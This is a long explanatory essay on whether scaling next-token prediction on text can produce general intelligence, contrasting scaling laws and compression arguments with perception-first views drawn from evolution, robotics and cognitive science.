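# Can scaling language models on text produce general intelligence? The dispute and the comparison with evolution

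## What is being scaled, and the order in which evolution worked

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train the large ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, mainly by having them predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Since the late 2010s, developers have done this with larger models, more text and far more computing power, and the resulting systems can write software, hold a conversation and solve hard problems in mathematics.

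Researchers disagree about where this leads. The scaling view is that predicting text, with enough computing power and modest additions, leads to general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks. The perception-first view is that general intelligence must be built on abilities to perceive, act and model the world that do not come from text. Its supporters often cite evolution, which produced animals that could see, move and plan hundreds of millions of years before any of them spoke. The shortcut view is that training on text makes use of what evolution and culture have already produced, and so yields a different kind of intelligence by a different route.

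### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in a training text, it assigns each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next.

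Take the sentence "The glass fell and broke", count each word as one token, and suppose a half-trained model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | glass | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The glass | fell | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The glass fell | and | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The glass fell and | broke | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability in the third column. It is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model's loss usually means the average over all tokens, which here is 2.48. Raising the number *e* to the power 2.48 gives the perplexity, about 12, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among 12 tokens at each step. Log-perplexity and loss are therefore the same quantity. If further training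 raises the probability of "broke" from 0.50 to 0.80, the loss at that token drops to 0.22 and the sentence average to 2.36.

Almost nobody could guess "glass" from "The", but anyone who knows what happens to falling glass could guess "broke" later in the sentence. A model can therefore reduce part of its loss only by learning regularities in the things that text describes, which is why anyone expects predicting text to produce intelligence. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that internet text records the outputs of human thinking, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning, so a model that predicts the text better is modelling those outputs better. A sceptic would reply that a good model of those outputs need not think the way people do.

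This first and usually longest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training uses. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to produce the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 operations. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Kearns reports that training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, the year that introduced the Transformer, the network design used by nearly all current language models. Before then, a tenfold increase took about five years.

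### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, model size and data grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss depended strongly on scale and very little on the network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width. When compute was allocated efficiently, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05.

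That exponent is small. Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The regularity of the trends impressed people. Some held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and Kearns attributes much of the decade's investment in AI to faith in them.

A pure power law would eventually carry the loss to zero, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve "must flatten out eventually" before then. Two years later a DeepMind team put the flattening into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

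L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it trains on more text. The 1.69 does not shrink at all. It estimates the entropy of natural text, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable even to a reader who knows everything relevant. No amount of training could reveal whether a writer is about to choose "broke" or "shattered".

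For the team's own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a fixed term of 1.69, a size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, would lower the loss to 1.86, a fall of less than 4 per cent. But the part of the loss that training can still remove would drop from 0.25 to 0.17, or by nearly 30 per cent. Scaling can look almost finished or still quite productive depending on which percentage one quotes, and neither measures intelligence. The fixed term limits how well a model can predict words, not what it can do in general.

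The formulas should also be treated with more caution than they sometimes are. The two teams disagreed about how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have raised both by the same factor, a little over three. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same compute. They trace the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for every run, and partly to its reliance on very small models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later reconstructed part of the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit and challenged its confidence intervals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on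 the theory of deep learning, advises treating any such law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem. Both formulas are now dated, and a later section covers the loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published.

A scaling law predicts loss on text similar to the training text, so even a perfect one would not settle the main dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether more scale will keep bringing gains, and whether those gains would add up to general intelligence. According to the review, both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to tasks and domains that are really new.

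### Text alone, and models built on text

GPT-3, which made scaling famous in 2020, was trained only on text. Developers now train their main systems on images and often sound as well. After pretraining, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. They also scale the compute a model uses while answering, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes.

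"Text alone is enough" and "a model built on text, with additions, is enough" are therefore two different claims. An argument that text cannot convey what a sunset looks like counts against the first but may not affect the second. The achievements of current systems are only weak evidence for the first claim, since reinforcement learning or images may have supplied what text lacked. The weakness of the second claim is that it can be stretched to cover too much. If the additions grew to include years of practice in robot bodies, the scaling view would have become its rival in all but name. The word "modest" in the definition of the scaling view therefore matters a good deal, and most of the serious disagreement in 2026 is about how much the additions contribute.

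### The order in which evolution worked

Animals with nervous systems existed by the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Mammals have been around for about 200 million years. A common estimate for the age of spoken language is 100,000 years, though some estimates run to several hundred thousand. This is the least certain of the dates here, because speech leaves no fossils. Writing is about 5,500 years old.

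The uncertainty about the age of speech makes little difference to the argument. If language is 100,000 years old, it has existed for only the last 0.05 per cent of the time that mammals have. If it is five times older, the figure is 0.25 per cent. Either way, perception, movement and simple planning came long before language, and writing, the form of language that language models are trained on, came last.

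The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI development with evolution in a newsletter letter, *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* (Ng, 2023). If AI development followed evolution, he wrote, its builders would start with insect-level intelligence, then move on to a mouse, perhaps a dog and a monkey, and finally a human. They would work on vision and the control of movement long before language. The reversal claim is that language models acquired abilities in the opposite order, with fluent language first and physical skill last. This fits an older observation, Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers.

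Ng's ladder is a rough account of evolutionary history. Living insects, mice and monkeys are our cousins, not our ancestors, and have been evolving for as long as we have. But the claim depends only on the broad order, which the dates support.

Ng does not think that this reversed order condemns language models, and points to the quantity of text they train on. A child might hear 10 million words a year, or 100 million by the age of ten. Someone who read day and night for a year would get through about 130 million. Ng gives GPT-3's training text as 500 billion words. Hoffmann and colleagues list the amount GPT-3 actually trained on as 300 billion tokens, which is somewhat over 200 billion words at the ratio of words to tokens in Kaplan's data. Even the lower figure is some two thousand times what the ten-year-old has heard. Ng concludes that there are "multiple paths to building intelligence",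 and that the path of evolution or of a growing child may not be the most efficient for an engineered system, but grants that a world seen only through text is impoverished.

Critics can also use these numbers. A learner that needs thousands of times more language than a child has poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs a lot of data to reach a given level of skill. Critics can argue that a child needs so little language because evolution had already built the rest of what the child needs.

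### What would count as general intelligence

Part of the dispute is over which tasks general intelligence must cover, so researchers on both sides can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. If "a very wide range of tasks" means only problems that a person could solve at a desk with pen and paper, a model trained on text could plausibly cover it. The same model fails if the range also includes cooking a meal in a stranger's kitchen, because it has no body.

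*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent attempt to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The 33 researchers who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on them. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built up over a century by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The abilities fall into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total score. The tasks are often simple, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

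| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition leaves out motor skill and touch, on the grounds that they reflect the quality of a system's actuators and sensors rather than its mind. Someone who holds the perception-first view would reject that separation. But the definition does not favour text-only systems. It includes sight and hearing, so a system that handled only text could score at most 80.

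Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 22 were for the three kinds of memory and 10 for sight and hearing. It scored zero only on storing new long-term memories, which people do all day and neither model could do. This is a failure to keep learning after training, and adding eyes or hands would not obviously fix it. These scores are from 2025 and do not show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

One reason to be cautious about the total is that it depends on the choice to weight the domains equally. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that this one leaves open whether performance on request is enough or whether a system must also act on its own. The ten domains also come from patterns in human test scores, and machines' abilities may not divide up the same way. When Kearns applied a similar analysis to language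 models' benchmark results, the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size.

Another definition, the "Levels of AGI" framework, rates depth of performance separately from breadth, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it, which makes general intelligence a matter of degree. A stricter tradition holds that intelligence emerges as a physical body interacts with a real environment, a hypothesis presented in the embodied AI chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). On this account, an agent that only observes, through text or video, cannot learn how to act. However, the chapter also describes a body as "not strictly necessary" for learning how causes work.

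Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the best-known critic of the scaling view, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents to the AAAI's survey for its 2025 report thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, including those using images and reinforcement learning, so their doubts extended well beyond training on text.

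## The case that predicting text at scale leads to general intelligence

Researchers who expect scaling to succeed cite a series of good results and an argument based on compression. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it. Compressing text as far as possible requires a model of whatever produced it, and since people write about nearly everything, that model would have to be very general. Further training can then put the model to use. A theorem supports the link between prediction and compression, but the later steps rest on plausible reasoning and mixed experimental evidence.

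### Prediction as compression

Compressing a file means storing it in fewer bits (0s and 1s) so that someone can recover it exactly. Compression gives short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content. The ideal code length for a token is its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Surprisal is the loss on that token in different units, and dividing the loss by 0.693 converts it to bits.

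A method from the 1970s called arithmetic coding turns these ideal lengths into a working code. Suppose the receiver already has the first word of "The glass fell and broke", and the invented probabilities are the same as before. Sender and receiver each have a copy of the same model. They divide the line from 0 to 1 among the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. "Glass" gets a hundredth of the line, say from 0.30 to 0.31. They then divide that stretch in the same way among the candidates for the next token, and so on.

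| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Stretch of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| fell | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.3040 to 0.3045 |
| and | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.3042 to 0.3043 |
| broke | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30420 to 0.30425 |

Any number in the last stretch identifies all four words, so the sender transmits one such number in binary. Here the 16 digits 0100110111100001 are enough, compared with 160 for ordinary storage at 8 bits per character. The surprisals add up to 14.3 bits, and rounding adds the other 1.7. Even for a long text, rounding adds only a couple of bits, as Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence*. To decode, the receiver sees that the number lies in the stretch for "glass", gives "The glass" to the model to learn how to divide that stretch, and repeats the process for the remaining words.

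A model with lower loss therefore produces smaller files. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that one can calculate the file size from the loss without running the encoder. Nobody in the dispute contests this equivalence between prediction and compression, which *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces to Claude Shannon's work in 1948.

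The theory also describes an ideal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff defined in 1964. It combines the forecasts of every possible prediction program, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. If a rival program is a million bits long, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most a million bits more than the rival to encode any data, however long the data are. It is hard to imagine a more general learner, and all it does is predict. But nobody can build it, because it would have to run every possible program. The theory therefore shows that a perfect predictor would be extremely general, but not how general a merely good one is.

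### Compressing images with a text model

One way to find out is to give a text model data other than text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues did this with DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained on web pages, books and code. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, images and recorded speech, split the data into 2,048-byte chunks, and compressed the chunks by arithmetic coding with Chinchilla's predictions, without further training. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and sound, and gzip is a general-purpose compressor.

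| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| Small Transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |

The paper's abstract reports even better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained on text compressed images and speech better than formats designed for them. Its parameters were fixed, so it must have picked up the regularities of each chunk from the opening bytes and used them to predict the rest. The small Transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, could not do this and more than doubled the size of the images.

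This result was striking in 2023. It shows that training on a lot of varied text can produce a general skill at continuing patterns, but not that the model had learned anything about what the pictures were of. The images were grey patches of 32 by 64 pixels, and PNG was designed for whole pictures. Predicting that a pixel will resemble its neighbours is also much simpler than recognising a dog. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla fill in the right half of a picture, row by row, the output was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's.

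A receiver also needs the model to decode the file, and Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Including them raises the compressed size from 48 per cent of the original to about 14,000 per cent. Greene found the same problem with Qwen3, a newer family of models. The smallest one compresses news articles from 2026, published after its release, to 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip, but the model takes up 600 megabytes and the articles take up 1 megabyte.

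The model's size matters little when the body of text being compressed is large enough, and training sets are very large. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, its 1.4 trillion training tokens would compress to about 490 gigabytes. Adding 140 gigabytes for the model brings the total to 630, compared with about 5,600 for the raw text at four characters per token.

Another scheme, prequential coding, avoids sending the parameters. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes a batch of text with the current model, the receiver decodes it, and both train on that batch in exactly the same way, so their models stay identical. The total message length is the sum of all the losses during training, plus the length of a short program. A model therefore compresses well if its loss falls quickly. This should interest critics of language models, because it rewards sample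 efficiency, which these models are bad at.

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu present a system that does well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The system has no pretraining and works purely by compressing the puzzle it is given. Its performance supports the idea that compression can produce intelligent behaviour, but not the idea that the data should be language.

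### What the last bits contain

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes what a model has to learn during training to keep improving. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs reduces this to about 5 bits. Learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together reduces it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences. Branwen estimates human performance at about 0.7 bits.

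The harder something is to learn, the less it improves a model's predictions. Branwen's example is a sentence about someone called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random makes a mistake that any reader would notice, yet always getting it right improves its predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character introduced ten sentences ago is alive or dead improves them by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen's slogan "The last bits are deepest" refers to this stage, when the model has already learned spelling and grammar and most of its remaining errors involve cause and effect, common sense or people's intentions.

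Suppose a detective novel of 450,000 characters has six suspects and ends with the words "The murderer was" and a name. A model that cannot identify the murderer gives each suspect a probability of one in six, so its prediction loss on the name is 2.58 bits. A model that can identify the murderer gives the right name a probability of 0.95, which reduces the loss to 0.07 bits. To achieve that 2.5-bit reduction by inference from the text, the model has to work out who was in the house, whose alibi depends on a stopped clock, and who knew about the will. At 0.7 bits per character, the loss over the whole novel is about 315,000 bits, so identifying the murderer reduces the average loss by less than one part in 100,000.

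The example favours the scaling view because following the plot may be the easiest way to predict the name reliably in novels the model has never seen. But simpler methods can predict it fairly well. Murderers in fiction tend to be people the reader has met early and not suspected much. If rules of thumb like that raised the probability of the right name to 0.4, the model would achieve half of the possible reduction in loss without working out the crime from the clues. Learning from reviews that give away the ending would work better still. Anything that improves prediction lowers the loss, whether or not it involves understanding.

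### Low average loss and rare failures

Critics can use Branwen's arithmetic against his argument. If understanding a plot hardly affects a model's average prediction error, a model can have a very low average error and still fail to understand plots. More generally, the tokens that matter most to a reader, such as the name of the murderer or the "not" in a medical instruction, are a tiny share of all tokens.

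Branwen asked how anyone could deny real understanding to a model that got below 0.7 bits per character and predicted every string as well as a person. Greene's largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, scores 0.60 bits per byte on the 2026 news articles, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. Yet the model is modest by 2026 standards, and nobody thinks it understands everything. The comparison is rough because estimates of human performance vary widely (Shannon's own range from 0.6 to 1.3) and the score depends on the text (the same model scores 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*). Still, a model can evidently match people's average by being much better at the shallow part of the task, such as predicting which stock phrase a journalist will use, while remaining worse at the deep part.

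One reply is that Branwen requires human-level prediction of every string, which an average cannot establish. A more substantial reply is that training adjusts the model in response to the loss at each token. An uninformed prediction of the murderer's name produces a loss of 1.79 nats, about the same as Chinchilla's average loss per token, so the resulting correction is of ordinary size, though such corrections are rare. The skills involved are also useful outside detective novels, since keeping track of who knows what helps in predicting court reports, histories and emails about a software fault.

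Small improvements in average loss can also matter a lot over a long piece of work. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes the proof 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.99 per cent of the time completes it 90 per cent of the time. The loss per step differs by only 0.0009. The effect is smaller for real models, which can notice and repair some mistakes, but the example shows why a very small change in loss might make an unreliable model useful.

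The reply gives a reason to expect deeper abilities as loss falls, but no way to tell when they will appear. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay that answers Branwen directly, focuses on this gap. Its author accepts that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, but objects that enthusiasts expect the next feasible model to be much smarter mainly because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Branwen had the same worry, and called the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing on its own. The approach might have needed more text than exists, or models might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

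The evidence since then has favoured Branwen. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's own follow-up, concluded that the hypothesis had held up. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has since come with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills. But the link between loss and ability is still known only from observation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

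A highly capable model can also have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in text. They are concerned that companies might game a limit on perplexity, but the example also shows that loss measures how well a model fits a particular body of text, and that some of that fit has nothing to do with intelligence.

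### Text as stored culture

The argument so far would apply to any rich stream of data. A video of a forest also has causes behind it, and a good enough predictor of the video would have to model them. Explaining why text in particular should produce something like human intelligence requires a reason to think text is special.

In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that a vocabulary is a collection of abstractions that other people have already discovered. Very few of us could invent number words, but a child who grows up hearing them learns to count exactly. Every language contains thousands of such ready-made ideas, which are far easier to learn than to reinvent. Lupyan and colleagues therefore describe vocabularies as compression schemes that generations of speakers have worked out together.

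The word "alibi" shows how this might help a predictor. It combines the facts that a person cannot be in two places at once, that a crime happens at a certain place and time, and that other people can vouch for where someone was. A system that learned only from video would have to discover that these facts are worth combining into one concept. In text, the same word already marks that concept in thousands of different stories, and a system has to work out what the stories have in common to predict what follows the word. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a powerful enough learner trained on language acquires a model of "the world through human eyes", including some of its causal structure.

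They also make a prediction that would count against their view if it failed. They expect an AI system without language to be able to match the intelligence of other animals, but to struggle with analogies, with other people's states of mind, and with learning the many human skills that have nothing to do with survival. A direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Until someone does this properly, it remains possible that training on text succeeds simply because the internet contains an enormous amount of it in a form that takes little computation to process.

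Even if Lupyan and colleagues are right about language, "through human eyes" is an important qualification. Vocabulary reflects the distinctions that people found worth talking about. People rarely write down how hard to grip a wet glass, because readers already know. Learning abstractions from human language also doesn't show that a system could have discovered them itself. That matters a good deal if general intelligence includes finding new ones. The argument explains why a language model can learn so much so efficiently, but it fits the shortcut view at least as well as the scaling view.

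### Putting the predictor to work

A base model is awkward to use. It may answer a question, or it may follow it with five more, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers therefore train the model further and add software that lets it search, run programs and keep notes. From the outside, a modern AI system looks like a collection of different techniques.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this appearance is misleading. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the various methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the single, simpler process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. In an earlier *Nature* interview reported by The Decoder, he said that pretraining builds a world model, an internal picture of reality. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*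 that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software applies it.

Reinforcement learning gives this view some support, because it needs some successes to begin with. Suppose the task is to write a particular program of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000. A system that picked tokens at random would produce it about once in 10^470 attempts, so reinforcement learning would never have anything to reinforce. A base model trained on millions of programs might write a working version once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

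This shows that later training depends on pretraining, but not that pretraining supplies most of the intelligence. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among those whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of benchmarks still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that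 follows.

A defender of Pachocki could answer that the base model already had these abilities and that reinforcement learning only made them reliable. That may be true of some of them. Benchmark scores cannot show which, because a model that rarely uses an ability scores much the same as one that lacks it. The scaling view allows for only modest additions to text prediction. Reinforcement learning counts as modest if it mostly brings out what prediction has learned, but not if it creates new abilities on a large scale, in which case text prediction was a very good starting point for further training of a different kind.

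### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

A model that perfectly predicted what people write would also reproduce their mistakes. Given the opening of an essay by a weak physics student, it ought to continue with physics at that student's level. On this view, training on human text leads to human ability but no further.

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement) roughly estimates the ceiling on a model's ability. It assumes that the training text includes a little writing by people with IQs of up to about 160, and guesses that a model could extrapolate to probably 180, maybe 200 and perhaps 220 before its ability levelled off. These numbers should not be taken literally, because IQ ranks people against one another, and a score of 220 would be eight standard deviations above the mean, which is rarer than one person in a trillion. But it is reasonable to expect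 a model to become less reliable the further it goes beyond anything in its training text.

The most common reply is that predicting a writer can take more ability than the writer had, so the task does not become easy once a model matches the people it predicts. Imagine a web page with the line "8633 = 89 × 97". Its author could have picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to find the factors, which is harder. For numbers of several hundred digits, no known method can do this on ordinary computers. The author of the detective novel also started from the answer, choosing the murderer first and adding the clues afterwards. Scientific papers often report in a sentence results that took years of experiments to find.

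A model can also outperform individual writers by combining what many of them wrote. Suppose that 60 per cent of writers answer a question correctly and the others make various mistakes. A model that reproduces this mixture is right 60 per cent of the time, but its most probable answer is always the correct one. Choosing the most probable answer fails when most writers make the same mistake. The model may also contain knowledge of medicine, Hungarian law and organic chemistry, a combination that no single writer has.

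These replies show that the training task has no ceiling at human level, but they don't show that a model will exceed that level, since text also contains plenty of things that no feasible amount of training would let a model predict. The problem of the physics student also remains. Even a model that had learned enough physics to recognise exactly which mistake the student is about to make would still write down the mistake, because that is the best prediction.

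Reinforcement learning offers a way past the limits of imitation because it can reward something other than prediction. It can reward a correct proof whether or not any person would have written it, so a model that began by imitating text need not be limited to what imitation can achieve. This preserves the claim that text with additions is enough for general intelligence, but weakens the claim that text alone is enough. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. It is harder to apply to a judgement about a patient or a theory that needs a new experiment, because the correction has to come from the world and may take years.

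## The case for building on perception and action first

Several researchers think text is the wrong place to start, though they disagree about what should come first. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec argue from the history of evolution. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues from how infants and animals think. Yann LeCun wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants them to learn from the results of their own actions. These arguments have different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

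| Position | What a system needs first | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | The ability to sense and act in a changing environment | Building complete robots, starting with simple ones |
| Tenenbaum | World models, and the ability to plan with them | Partly built in, as in animal brains |
| LeCun | The ability to predict what actions will do | Learning from video and other sensory data |
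| Sutton | A goal, and feedback on whether actions achieve it | Trial and error that never stops |

### The argument from evolutionary time

In a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks compared how long different abilities took to evolve. About 3 billion years passed between the first single-celled life and the first vertebrates, while language is very recent. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense enough of its surroundings to survive. He therefore argued that AI researchers should build complete robots with simple abilities and add more in layers. One layer might stop a robot from hitting things, the next might make it wander, and another might make it head for distant places. Brooks wanted robots to rely on their sensors instead of keeping an internal model of the world. Tenenbaum, LeCun and Sutton,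 by contrast, all think an intelligent machine needs such a model.

Moravec started from the failures of robots. In 1988 he pointed out that a computer could fairly easily match an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, because animals that were bad at them tended to die young. It has had little time to improve abstract reasoning, so people find reasoning hard. Seeing feels easy only because a large and highly refined part of the brain handles it without our noticing.

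A task can feel hard even when it needs little computation, as arithmetic does. By Moravec's estimate, a person doing sums by hand uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If an engineer could rewire the same brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as early computers. Computers looked brilliant at arithmetic because brains are so badly arranged for it. Engineers who turned to vision and movement had to match brains at what they do best.

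Moravec expected robots to develop in roughly the same order as animals. His 1985 essay *Robots That Rove* compares animals by the size of their nervous systems, from about a thousand brain cells in slugs and worms to a million in the smartest insects. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) puts the best robots of the time on a level with the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade could give robots the sensory and motor skills of a reptile. This was too optimistic, as even the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner launched in 2002 by Brooks's company iRobot, found its way around a room largely by bumping into things. Moravec did not oppose scaling, since he expected progress to come from faster computers.

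Moravec's paradox does not by itself count against language models. If reasoning is a recent and fairly simple skill, engineers might be able to produce it without first producing sight or movement, as they had already done on a small scale with the checkers programs of the 1980s. Brooks's argument also depends on the premise that language and reasoning are simple only for a creature that can already perceive and act.

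From this premise, Brooks and others argued that human language rests on nonlinguistic abilities, and they predicted that a program without those abilities could not sustain language at a convincing human level. That prediction has held up poorly. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, written a year after ChatGPT's release, Brooks concedes that ChatGPT does well enough for most everyday conversation. He calls the old arguments "challenged or broken" and admits he does not know how to fix them.

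Brooks still thinks that a machine needs grounding in physical reality to understand things as people do, but he admits that this conflicts with his earlier reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rule book, and argued that following rules isn't understanding. Brooks replied in 2002 that the room as a whole might understand Chinese, and that the example misleads because a person would take decades to follow the rules. ChatGPT follows its rules at the speed of conversation, so by that reasoning it understands Chinese. Brooks denies that it does, but his denial is hard to test because it allows a system to have excellent conversations without understanding them. Only his prediction that perception and movement will be the last things such systems master remains testable.

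### World models first, then language

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues that intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world, infer its current state, and choose actions likely to achieve a goal. This argument is about how minds work, so it does not depend on how long evolution took to produce them. A mouse can do all this with no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours. It has to estimate what each action might lead to, how likely each result is, and whether the reward is worth it. Children can also do this before they learn to talk, and Tenenbaum thinks this is partly why they learn language so quickly. Language then greatly extends the ability by letting people learn from others and imagine situations that nobody has experienced.

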